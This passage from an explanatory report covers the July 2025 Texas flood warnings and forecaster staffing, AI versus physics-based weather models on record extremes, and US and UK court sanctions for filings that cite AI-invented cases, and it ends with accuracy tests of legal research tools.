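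These laws give the job to the agency but don't require a person to approve each warning. The weather service's instructions leave that decision to local office staff. The service could probably let software issue some warnings automatically mainly by rewriting those instructions. The 2017 law protects the outreach post more firmly than the forecaster's decision, and even that post was vacant at the Austin/San Antonio office when the floods came.

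### Forecast, warning and response in Texas

The Inspector General's timeline covers Hunt and Kerrville, a larger town about 9.5 miles downstream:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 July, 1:18 p.m. | Flood watch for eight counties, with no phone alert |
| 4 July, 1:14 a.m. | Flash flood warning for an area including Hunt, with the first phone alert |
| About 3:00 a.m. | The river reaches flood stage at Hunt |
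| 3:39–3:43 a.m. | Forecasters phone the county's emergency coordinator and sheriff's office, but nobody answers |
| 4:03 a.m. | Flash flood emergency, the most urgent kind of alert, for the Hunt area |
| 4:32 a.m. | Forecasters reach the sheriff's office |
| 5:10 a.m. | The river at Hunt reaches 37.5 feet |
| 5:34 a.m. | First phone alert for the river at Kerrville |
| About 6:00 a.m. | The river reaches flood stage at Kerrville |
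| 6:19 a.m. | Forecasters reach the emergency coordinator |

Forecasters correctly judged that a flood was likely but underestimated the rain. They issued a flood watch almost 12 hours before the first warning, and meteorologists considered the alerts timely, according to Scientific American's *Texas Flood Forecasts Were Accurate but Not Sufficient to Save Lives* (2025). But in the 1:14 a.m. warning, forecasters reported one to two inches of rain so far and predicted one to three more. By 4:03 a.m., four to ten inches had fallen, and they expected another two to four.

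The warning worked much better for Hunt than for Kerrville, where people had only 26 minutes between the phone alert and flood stage. At 3:33 a.m., nearly two and a half hours before flood stage, forecasters had predicted moderate flooding at Kerrville, but they issued the prediction as a river flood warning, which does not trigger phone alerts, emergency broadcasts or weather radio. The delay therefore came partly from the rules for distributing warnings.

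The weather service aims to give 65 minutes' notice of flash floods. NOAA objected to applying this goal to single places, because it is a national average and the office had averaged 99 minutes across 43 flash floods that week. The Inspector General replied that an average hides differences between communities. For example, Hunt and Kerrville's average of 66 minutes would meet the goal despite the difference in notice between them.

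The phone alerts also left out a lot of information. The first described a "dangerous and life-threatening situation" and told people not to travel unless they were fleeing a flood or under an evacuation order. It did not mention the river or tell people to move to higher ground. The 3:35 a.m. alert repeated the same message with a new end time, and the 4:03 a.m. alert changed "warning" to "emergency" and "dangerous" to "extremely dangerous". The full text of the 4:03 alert urged people to seek higher ground, but the phone version left that out. Texas governor Greg Abbott said that locals deal with flash floods all the time and would not have expected a wall of water almost 30 feet high, OPB (2025) reported.

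The worst of the documented failures to respond were at Camp Mystic, a riverside summer camp where 25 campers and two counsellors died. *Texas lawmakers issue final Camp Mystic investigative report* (Nogueras Ramos, 2026) describes how the camp received weather alerts on 3 July but had no written emergency plan that met state requirements and had assigned staff no evacuation duties. Investigators found that probably nobody except the director was watching the weather that night, according to the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026). Counsellors also could not reach the camp's owners during the flood.

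A better rainfall forecast might have persuaded the camp to move children in daylight, but it would not have given the camp a plan or got county officials to answer the phone. The forecasters also had no river gauge upstream of Hunt on the branch that runs past the camp, and had hoped that local officials could describe conditions there. When nobody answered, they declared the 4:03 a.m. emergency based on radar and rain gauges alone.

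### Staffing

Six of the Austin/San Antonio office's 27 posts were vacant. Three had been empty since before 2025, and three staff left in May 2025 under federal incentives to resign or retire. The office kept two meteorologists late on the evening of 3 July, but the second went home at 2 a.m., an hour before the river reached flood stage at Hunt. That left two lead meteorologists on duty until 7 a.m. Between 3:19 and 4:03 a.m. they issued six warnings or updates for Kerr County and made at least four calls that went unanswered.

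Both told the Inspector General that two people were enough. Other staff said the vacancies had not affected their warnings. The Inspector General recorded these views without testing them, and the weather service had not assessed the risk of leaving the posts empty. According to Scripps News, Senator Chuck Schumer said the review confirmed that the government's cost-cutting programme had "gutted" the weather service. The review does not establish that, but it also does not rule out that a third forecaster would have phoned the county sooner.

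The vacant outreach post may have mattered more before the flood than during it. Some Kerr County officials had no account on the chat system that forecasters use to reach local agencies, and signing them up is the kind of work a warning coordination meteorologist does. But the post had been empty only since May, so those officials probably lacked accounts before then. The office filled the post in November 2025.

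The weather service lost about 550 jobs nationally, according to Futurism. NOAA has promised to refill many of them, and the Inspector General is reviewing staffing at local offices across the country. Replacing the lost experience will take longer than filling the jobs. At the river forecast centre that advises the Austin/San Antonio office, three of the four senior hydrologist posts were vacant, and managers worried about losing experienced staff.

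### Qualifications without a licence

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, sets international standards for forecasters. Under these standards, a meteorologist must have a university-level education in subjects such as atmospheric physics and dynamics. Separate competency standards describe what people in particular jobs must be able to do, such as monitor the weather, forecast hazards and communicate warnings.

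The standards are most binding in aviation. In Annex 3 to the Chicago Convention, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) requires countries to ensure that forecasters who serve international flights meet the WMO's requirements for qualifications, competence and training. Countries can formally notify ICAO that their own rules differ.

The United States has no general licence for forecasters, and the American Meteorological Society's certificates for broadcasters and consultants are voluntary. Federal hiring rules require government meteorologists to have a suitable degree or an equivalent mix of education and experience. These rules check qualifications at the time of hiring, but they do not test whether someone who has worked with good model guidance for 20 years can still recognise when it is wrong. Competency assessments could test this, but only if they included cases in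 which the models had failed.

### What forecasters add to the guidance

In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), Novak and colleagues compared human forecasts with the computer models they were based on. Over two decades, the Center's forecasters did 20–40% better than the two main American models at predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall the next day. They beat the European Centre's model by 5–15%. When they changed a temperature forecast by 8°F or more, they usually improved it a lot.

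However, the forecasters did not beat the best ensemble guidance once software had corrected its known biases. They still improved raw model output a lot, but added much less to the best product available. The Hurricane Center's 2025 intensity forecasts for the eastern Pacific showed a similar pattern.

Forecasters still have a role because these scores measure rain, temperature and wind, while a warning also depends on who is in danger and what they will understand. Carl Schreck, a climate scientist at North Carolina State University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people are still needed to digest all the models. That is plausible, but to know how much people add, researchers would have to measure the quality of warnings, not just the accuracy of rainfall forecasts.

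### AI models and record-breaking weather

Forecasters might expect to contribute most when the weather breaks records, because AI models learn from past weather, which doesn't include the new extremes. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) supported that expectation in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, and published the final version in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

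The researchers found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds for each place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, then looked for new records in 2020. They counted 162,751 heat records, though one heatwave can produce thousands because each place and time counts separately. They compared three AI models with the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based model. Most of the AI models were more accurate on temperature overall, but the physics-based model was more accurate on heat, cold and wind records at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their predictions were capped.

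The AI models in that test each gave a single forecast, and training them to minimize average error blurs forecasts of extreme heat as it does forecasts of hurricanes. Suppose the record is 41°C and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42°C. A perfect model trained this way predicts the average, 40°C, so it never forecasts a record and is two degrees too low when one occurs. A model that always predicted 42°C would be exactly right on record-breaking days, despite being less accurate overall. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also examining cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record, and the physics-based model still performed better. But that check did not remove the mismatch between an average and a single possible outcome.

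An ensemble avoids the mismatch because a third of its forecasts can show 42. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two Google ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 24% and 21% better on the probability of record heat. Across all lead times, 39–45% of heat records exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles.

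A simple statistical correction cut the physics-based ensemble's complete misses to 9–16%, about as low as the AI models', but improved its probability score by only 14%. The AI ensembles also did less well when checked against weather station data. They still beat the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, but about half of the station records were above every AI forecast, so a forecaster who treated the highest AI forecast as the worst case would often be wrong.

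*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on the same year. Two days ahead, they scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble on heat records. For heat that exceeded the old record by at least two standard deviations of the local monthly highs, the advantage grew to 55–62%. But there were only 28 such cases, and the physics-based ensemble had predicted about eight times too many. Much of the AI advantage therefore came from fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, one of the Google models did 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble. Results for wind were mixed, and one small AI model was worse throughout.

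The two October 2026 studies also found opposite faults in the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted heat records too rarely, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted the most extreme heat far too often. The studies differed in how extreme the heat they examined was, and they mainly used different reconstructions of the actual weather. Those reconstructions often differ. For 2022, one contains 622,799 heat records and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both.

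Forecasters therefore no longer have good reason to trust physics-based models over AI as a general rule when heat records are at stake. The case for AI is weaker for wind. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that AI ensembles still underestimate the peak winds of tropical cyclones. None of these tests covers extreme rainfall, which Zhang and colleagues left out because the reference data for rain are unreliable. A forecaster in Texas therefore can't use these studies to decide which model to believe before a flash flood.

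### Snellman's warning

In *Operational forecasting using automated guidance* (1977), the weather service meteorologist Leonard Snellman supported automation but objected to how some managers wanted to use it. He feared that forecasters would stop practising meteorology and just pass on what the computer produced, a condition he called "meteorological cancer". He predicted that the public would then get worse forecasts than the science allowed.

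Later evidence supports only part of this. Novak's results show that forecasters were still improving on raw models decades later, so they could not have been passing the output on unexamined. They did not beat the best corrected guidance, which could mean that they had lost skill or that the guidance had improved. If a model's average error falls from four degrees to two and the forecaster's falls from three to two, the forecaster has become more accurate but no longer improves on the model. Neither figure measures how well the forecaster would do without guidance.

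Snellman's fear about skill remains plausible but unproven without a direct test, which would resemble the simulator studies of pilots. The weather service could ask forecasters to prepare some practice forecasts without guidance and others from a model run with a planted error, then repeat the exercise every few years. This would cost little, because the forecasts could be checked against recorded weather.

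### A map with invented towns

In January 2026, the weather service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on social media. The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed "Whata Bod" just to the south. Neither place exists. Mellen reported in the Washington Post article *‘Whata Bod’* that the agency confirmed the office had used generative AI to make the base map.

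Anyone who compared the labels with an ordinary map would have caught this error, even without meteorological skill. The agency said it corrected the map quickly, but the post went up on a Saturday and came down on Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it. The previous November, the Rapid City, South Dakota, office had released an image with misspelled place names and the Google Gemini logo, though the agency did not confirm that AI had made it.

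The mistake suggests that review can fail when staff treat part of a product as decoration. It is not evidence against AI weather models, which are a different technology, and the wind forecast itself may have been sound. The weather service told Mellen that using AI in public material was uncommon but not prohibited. As Du and colleagues describe it, NOAA's requirement of human oversight and final approval refers to text and software, so it is unclear whether it covered a map. The agency could extend the rule to images without a change in the law. It would also need to say who checks the place names, because people use them in an emergency to tell whether a warning applies to them.

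## Courts and lawyers who cited cases that AI invented

A lawyer who files a case that AI invented has to explain it to a judge. By late July 2026, US courts had dealt with at least 1,240 cases involving false material from AI, and lawyers had filed the material in about two in five of the recent ones. The duty to check citations is much older than AI, and judges have applied it without waiting for new rules. Some have also imposed much larger penalties, but the number of cases has not visibly fallen so far.

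### Mata v. Avianca

A passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca in New York made the problem famous. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such cases by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, the passenger's lawyers had trouble finding federal precedents through their limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

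In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, and he punished them largely for standing by the fake opinions after they were challenged instead of correcting the record.

### The Oregon winery case

*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* was a family dispute over a winery in southern Oregon. Over five months, the plaintiffs' side filed three briefs containing 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations, according to *Parade of Horribles* (2026), an article on the Washington State Bar Association's blog, NWSidebar.

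Several people could have caught the invented cases. The court found that the lawyers had not run the citations through a citator, a standard service that shows whether a case is still good law. The lead lawyer was visiting the Oregon court and had a local lawyer on the case. According to the order, quoted in Oregon Catalyst's *More AI Hallucinations in an Oregon Court*, the local lawyer said he had taken no part in the briefs and had not known that the court's rules required him to review them. One of the clients may have produced the false material with an AI tool.

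When the false citations were discovered, the lawyers did not explain them but offered to file a list of corrections if the defendants pursued a motion for sanctions. The client's possible role emerged only in the later litigation over sanctions.

In December 2025, Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke struck out the briefs, dismissed the plaintiffs' claims permanently and fined the lead lawyer $15,500. He called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", according to ABA Journal. He calculated the fine with a formula that Chief Judge Lagesen (2025) of Oregon's appeals court had used nine days earlier in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* to fine a lawyer for a brief with similar faults. Charlotin lists two invented cases, one invented quotation and a $2,000 fine in *Ringo*. Both fines fit a rate of $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation. Fixed rates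 make fines predictable but don't account for how much each falsehood mattered to the argument.

The court later added $94,704 in costs and legal fees, bringing the total to about $110,200, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). The local lawyer owed 15% of the added amount, about $14,200, for briefs he said he had not worked on. In October 2026 the total was still the largest US penalty in Charlotin's database, according to the legal software company Vaquill.

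Dismissing the claims was harsher than any fine, and it punished the clients. Clarke justified it by citing evidence that one of them had been involved, though NWSidebar's account suggests only that this was likely. The same federal court treated another firm very differently that year. That firm had accidentally filed two invented citations, but it promptly admitted the problem and took steps that satisfied the court.

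### Two appeals courts on what a signature means

In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge John Bush (2026) writes that the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact in briefs about a fireworks show in Tennessee. One brief cited *Jones v. Hamilton County* as holding that courts cannot impose a certain penalty on people who represent themselves. The volume and page number led to unrelated cases from another court. There is a real decision called *Jones v. Hamilton County*, but in it the judges upheld that penalty.

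After a footnote in the city's brief raised doubts about the citations, the Sixth Circuit ordered the two lawyers to supply copies of every authority, explain how they had checked them and say whether they had used AI. They refused, arguing among other things that the order was void because a clerk had signed it. In March 2026 the court fined them $15,000 each and made them pay the other side's legal fees for three appeals, plus double costs. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court never expressly found that the citations came from AI.

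In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum case in the Ninth Circuit, a California firm's brief cited two cases that did not exist and attributed false quotations to real ones. A writer who was not yet a licensed lawyer had drafted it, and the firm's lawyers admitted that they "do not normally vet citations" when reviewing such drafts. One of them noticed the nonexistent cases while preparing for the hearing. The lawyers then told the court that these were typing errors and offered real cases that did not support the argument. At the hearing, one of them denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible.

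The Ninth Circuit held that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a false brief, however they produced it. It also held that lawyers must do more than confirm that a case exists and is roughly on the right subject. They must "read and reason", which means reading every cited authority and judging whether it supports the point. This makes the duty of competence much more specific for court filings. Reading 30 cited cases at 20 minutes each would take ten hours, which could use up much of the time saved by drafting with AI.

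The lawyers' clients won the appeal, but the court fined both lawyers $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must also declare in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether anyone used AI. The court said it might have imposed lighter penalties if the lawyers had been honest from the start.

### The duties that make checking compulsory

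Four duties do most of the work in the United States:

| Duty | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure | Anyone who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims |
| Candour to the court | Lawyers must not knowingly misstate the law, and must correct false statements they have made |
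| Competence | Lawyers must have the knowledge and take the care that the work requires |
| Supervision | Senior lawyers must take reasonable steps to ensure that colleagues and staff meet these standards |

Rule 11 applies in federal trial courts and covers people who represent themselves. The other three come from rules of professional conduct, which licensing bodies enforce and courts often apply. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a federal court said that a supervising lawyer should at least read every filing and check its citations.

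The American Bar Association applied these duties to AI in its Formal Opinion 512 (2024). *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) summarises the opinion as requiring lawyers to know the risks, verify all output and supervise how others use the tools. The opinion is guidance and does not bind courts. It lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task, so it is more flexible than the Ninth Circuit's rule for court filings.

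In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing dispute, and in the other, a solicitor relying on a client's research had cited 18 that did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. It referred both lawyers to their regulators and told the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, because guidance alone had not worked.

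All these duties fall on the person who signs or supervises. None requires anyone to test the software first, so a company can sell a research tool without showing a regulator how often it is wrong. An insurer has sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence, alleging that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a settled claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. The lawsuit may test whether AI companies share some of the responsibility.

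Lawyers' obligation to check citations rests on both law and professional duty, so it is harder to remove than an agency's policy. Regulators are mostly adding detail to it. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the State Bar of California has proposed an explicit duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed that signing a filing should count as vouching for its citations, quotations and holdings. Courts have already punished the same conduct without such rules, so the main benefit would be that lawyers could no longer claim they didn't know about the obligation.

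### Whether the other side must check

Opposing lawyers are well placed to notice a false citation because they normally read the cases cited against them. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota trial court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked the other side's citations to cases that turned out not to exist. The court complained that it should not be the "last line of defense", according to the ABA Journal.

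Such criticism does not yet amount to a general duty to check an opponent's work, but missing a false citation can cost money. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated quotations and citations. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the court also refused to award the other side its fees, partly because that side's lawyers had not noticed the fabrications. The city in *Whiting*, which had raised the problem, recovered its fees.

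The incentive is sensible, although an innocent client must pay for the checking first and may never recover the cost. Opposing lawyers are also an unreliable safeguard. In *LNU*, the government's lawyers did not point out the other side's invented cases in their brief. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeals court set aside a trial judge's order in a divorce case because it relied on cases that did not exist.

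### Judges' own use of AI

Judges make these mistakes too. In 2025, two US federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew faulty orders and later said their staff had used AI. That December, a Scottish employment tribunal corrected a judgment containing false quotations but denied that AI was the cause. Charlotin lists the Scottish case as alleged AI use.

Rule 11 applies to the people who file papers in a case, not to the judge. A false citation in a judgment therefore stands until the judge or a higher court corrects it, and a litigant may have to pay for an appeal. Judges have their own codes of conduct, and courts are adding policies on AI. Demir reports that California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that deal with invented output. Such a policy is much easier to change than Rule 11.

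The EU's AI Act regulates AI tools as well as the people who use them. It classes a system as high-risk if the system is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Developers of these systems must meet the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight. The preamble says that AI may support judges but must not replace them, and that a human must make the final decision. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, are not classed as high-risk.

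These rules would not have covered the lawyers in *Mata*, because the category covers only tools used by courts or on their behalf. Developers of court systems assess their own compliance, without certification by an outside body. The obligations were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's simplification package postponed them to December 2027.

### What the counts measure

Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from AI. This material includes invented cases, false quotations, misdescribed real cases and outdated law. The database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and mere allegations, except some involving judges.

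Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, took the US figures from it on 27 July 2026. There were 11 cases in 2023 and 37 in 2024. The numbers then rose sharply:

| US cases | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All | 524 | 668 |
| People representing themselves | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Judges | 4 | 4 |
| With a fine or other monetary sanction | 97 | 58 |
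| With a disciplinary referral | 59 | 21 |

The pace more than doubled, from about 1.4 cases a day in 2025 to 3.2 in 2026. This does not show that AI users became more careless, because nobody records how many filings people prepare with AI, and the error rate can't be calculated without that number. For example, if 1% of 100,000 such filings contained a false citation one year and 0.5% of 400,000 did the next, the number of bad filings would double from 1,000 to 2,000 even though the error rate had halved.

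Judges and opposing lawyers are probably also looking harder for these errors than they did in 2023, and more people know to report cases to the database. Other errors are never reported to it. Demir cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters worldwide in October 2026, of which 933 involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. These errors are harder to spot than invented cases, so any such count probably misses a larger share of them.

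Courts could estimate the true rate by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. They would also need to check older filings, because people made mistakes before AI. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built citation-checking software that found several errors in briefs written before AI tools existed.

### Neglect or automation bias

Lawyers usually explain their errors while trying to avoid a penalty, so their accounts call for some caution. In July 2026 a lawyer in Washington State blamed dozens of errors on her unfamiliarity with two consumer AI tools. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) reports that the judge was unimpressed because the lawyer had done little to correct the errors after the other side pointed them out. Liu and colleagues found that other lawyers blamed a lack of time. That reasonably explains not reading 30 cases closely, but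 checking whether a case exists takes only a minute or two.

Some accounts suggest that lawyers were genuinely confused about where the text came from. An Oregon lawyer said his office prohibited AI for research and drafting but had used it to outline a brief. When his staff found few supporting cases in legal databases, they used ordinary search engines and copied citations from what looked like genuine legal analysis, according to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*. In Australia, a lawyer filed a list of authorities from an AI module built into his firm's practice software, and Charlotin records that nobody at the firm had checked the list.

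A lawyer who never looks up a citation may show the weak form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, which is hard to distinguish from negligence. The lawyers in *Mata* look more like the strong form, since they kept defending the cases after the court had questioned them. But Castel found "conscious avoidance", which suggests that they suspected the cases were fake and chose not to check.

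Trust in a machine cannot explain the *LNU* case, because the firm's lawyers believed that people had written the drafts. They simply neglected to check the citations. That habit was less dangerous when writers took citations from real cases, so generative AI could get these lawyers into trouble without making them more careless.

Small firms may be especially likely to cite invented cases. In an analysis for Stanford CIS, a centre for research on internet law, Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that about 90% of the firms were small or had a single lawyer. Such firms have fewer colleagues to review a draft, and some cannot afford full research subscriptions. But even a former federal prosecutor failed to verify a brief he had drafted with AI, and he received a public reprimand in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026).

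Court records probably understate automation bias, because when a lawyer reads a case and still accepts the software's wrong description of it, the error looks like ordinary bad reasoning. Researchers could test for the bias by giving lawyers the same draft with planted errors, telling half that AI wrote it and half that a junior colleague did. If the first group missed more errors, trust in AI would be part of the reason they missed them.

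### Whether sanctions deter

The Sixth Circuit chose $15,000 fines in *Whiting* partly because "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate", citing the steady stream of new cases. Liu and colleagues also note that false citations have kept increasing despite the sanctions. The increase is limited evidence that sanctions don't work, because AI use was spreading at the same time and false citations might have risen faster without any penalties.

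Punishment appears to have become less likely, although Langham describes a continuing crackdown. Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 19% of 2025 cases and 9% of 2026 cases, while disciplinary referrals fell from 11% to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases may still have been awaiting a decision on penalties, so the real difference is probably smaller.

The most common fines were between $1,000 and $5,000, so a lawyer who is unlikely to be fined can save money by not checking. If a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour skips ten hours of reading and has a one-in-50 chance of a $5,000 fine, the lawyer saves $3,000 worth of time and faces an expected fine of $100. Even one hour spent confirming that the cases exist would cost three times the expected fine. Suspension, lost clients and bad publicity can hurt far more, but they deter only lawyers who think someone will notice.

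People who represent themselves have no licence to lose, and many have no access to commercial legal databases. Courts often only warn them. If the threat of professional discipline strongly deterred lawyers, cases with invented citations should have grown more slowly among lawyers than among people representing themselves. Between 2025 and the first seven months of 2026, the daily number of these cases grew 2.2-fold for lawyers and 2.3-fold for people representing themselves. The comparison is rough because lawyers may have taken up AI faster, but it gives little sign that the risk to their licences has limited the number of cases.

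## How well legal research tools work and how they change lawyers' work

ChatGPT invented the cases in *Mata* because it was generating text without looking anything up. Specialised legal research tools search a database of real cases first, so they invent cases less often. They still misdescribe real cases and rely on overruled ones, and these errors take longer to find than invented cases. Even so, AI products scored higher than lawyers working without AI in a 2025 test. In trials, law students also worked faster with AI, but the trials were too short to show how years of use affect a lawyer's skills.

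### From a question to an answer

Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare this to an open-book exam.

Suppose a lawyer asks a legal research tool whether a landlord in Ohio can keep a tenant's deposit to pay for repainting. The tool converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for documents with similar lists. It may also search for keywords. It passes the question and the best matches to a language model, which writes an answer that cites them. Some tools then filter the answer, for example to remove citations to overruled cases.

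The search can return the wrong document because a case with similar wording is not always relevant. An Ohio decision and a Texas decision about deposits may use nearly the same words, but only the Ohio one can bind an Ohio court. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned a real case decided by a different judge, in which one party was named William Luther.

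The model can also retrieve the right document but misdescribe it. Judges usually set out an argument before rejecting it, and a model may present the rejected argument as the ruling. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money, but the Supreme Court had held the opposite. In another answer, the tool credited a court with a policy that the defendant company had announced to its customers.

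A third problem is that the tools can present overruled decisions as current law. Lexis+ AI described *Arturo D.*, a California decision on searching cars, as good law and cited as support *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it.

Filtering out citations to overruled cases can make such errors harder to find. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model had written the text, and left out any case marked as overruled. The missing citation would have helped a lawyer catch the false statement.

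### How a real citation can support a false claim

One answer from Lexis+ AI shows why looking up a citation may not be enough. Asked when courts apply the "undue burden" standard to abortion laws, the tool described the standard as current law and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*.

*Reynolds* is a real case that no court had overturned, and LexisNexis's own citator gave it a positive symbol. *Reynolds* describes the undue burden standard, which comes from an earlier Supreme Court decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. But the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, so the answer was wrong.

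A lawyer could confirm that *Reynolds* exists, remains good law and discusses the standard, and still give the client false advice. To find the error, the lawyer would have to notice that the rule came from *Casey* and check that case too. Anyone who followed the news in 2022 could easily catch this error, because *Casey* was overruled that year, but most overruled cases are much less famous.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes that tests measure whether a source has enough authority for the claim it is cited for. A dissenting opinion, an agency's web page and a binding statute may all contain the same sentence, but only the statute settles the question.

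### Tests of accuracy from 2024 to 2026

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial tools in spring 2024. They registered the questions in advance so they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. They counted an answer as false if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool gave no useful answer or no sources for its main claims.

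| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | False | False share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The AI research tools from LexisNexis and Westlaw, and Ask Practical Law AI, which like Westlaw belongs to Thomson Reuters, all gave false answers less often than GPT-4 working without a database. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Ask Practical Law AI gave few false answers mainly because few of its answers were complete. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" citations, which was true only in the sense that its links led to real documents.

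The researchers chose some questions to probe known weaknesses, including 22 with a false premise, so error rates in everyday work may have differed. LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test, and all these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared AI tools with lawyers, which the earlier test had not done. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, put 200 questions to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the sources 40% and presentation 10%.

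The AI products scored 74–78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products, at 80%, but the legal products scored six points higher on sources. Every participant except ChatGPT did much worse on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

The lawyers may have scored lower partly because they wrote shorter answers, which sometimes left out points that the graders were looking for. However, they received fewer zeros than the AI products. Vals AI also reports that the AI products won on 75% of questions by an average of 31 points, while the lawyers' average winning margin was nine. Those margins imply an overall lead of about 21 points, but the actual lead was five to nine, so it is safer to rely on the overall scores.

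The test also covered only products whose makers agreed to take part and did not withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were missing. Vals AI disclosed that at least one participant was also its customer.

In October 2026, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a stricter test also from Vals AI, tested 13 general models with search tools on 413 open-ended questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, was fully correct on 42.9% of them. The models did worse when they had to reconcile conflicting authorities.

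That figure comes from a stricter measure than the 80% of 2025, so it does not show that AI has got worse. Drozdov and colleagues counted an answer as fully correct only if it met every requirement for that question. If a question had eight requirements and a model met each one 90% of the time, it would meet all eight only 43% of the time. The stricter measure is often the relevant one for a lawyer, because missing one exception can lose a case. Newer models were already available, so the best result today is probably higher.

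*LexAgentHallu* (2026) tested 18 AI agents that research legal questions in several steps and found that they sometimes reached the right answer for the wrong reason. A lawyer who already knows the answer may approve such research without noticing that the cited cases don't support it.

Preference tests may reward a persuasive answer that is wrong. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which 16 professors answered 40 questions on contract law, then compared answers without knowing which came from AI. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Professors should be good at spotting errors in their own subject, so this is real evidence of quality, but it does not give an error rate.

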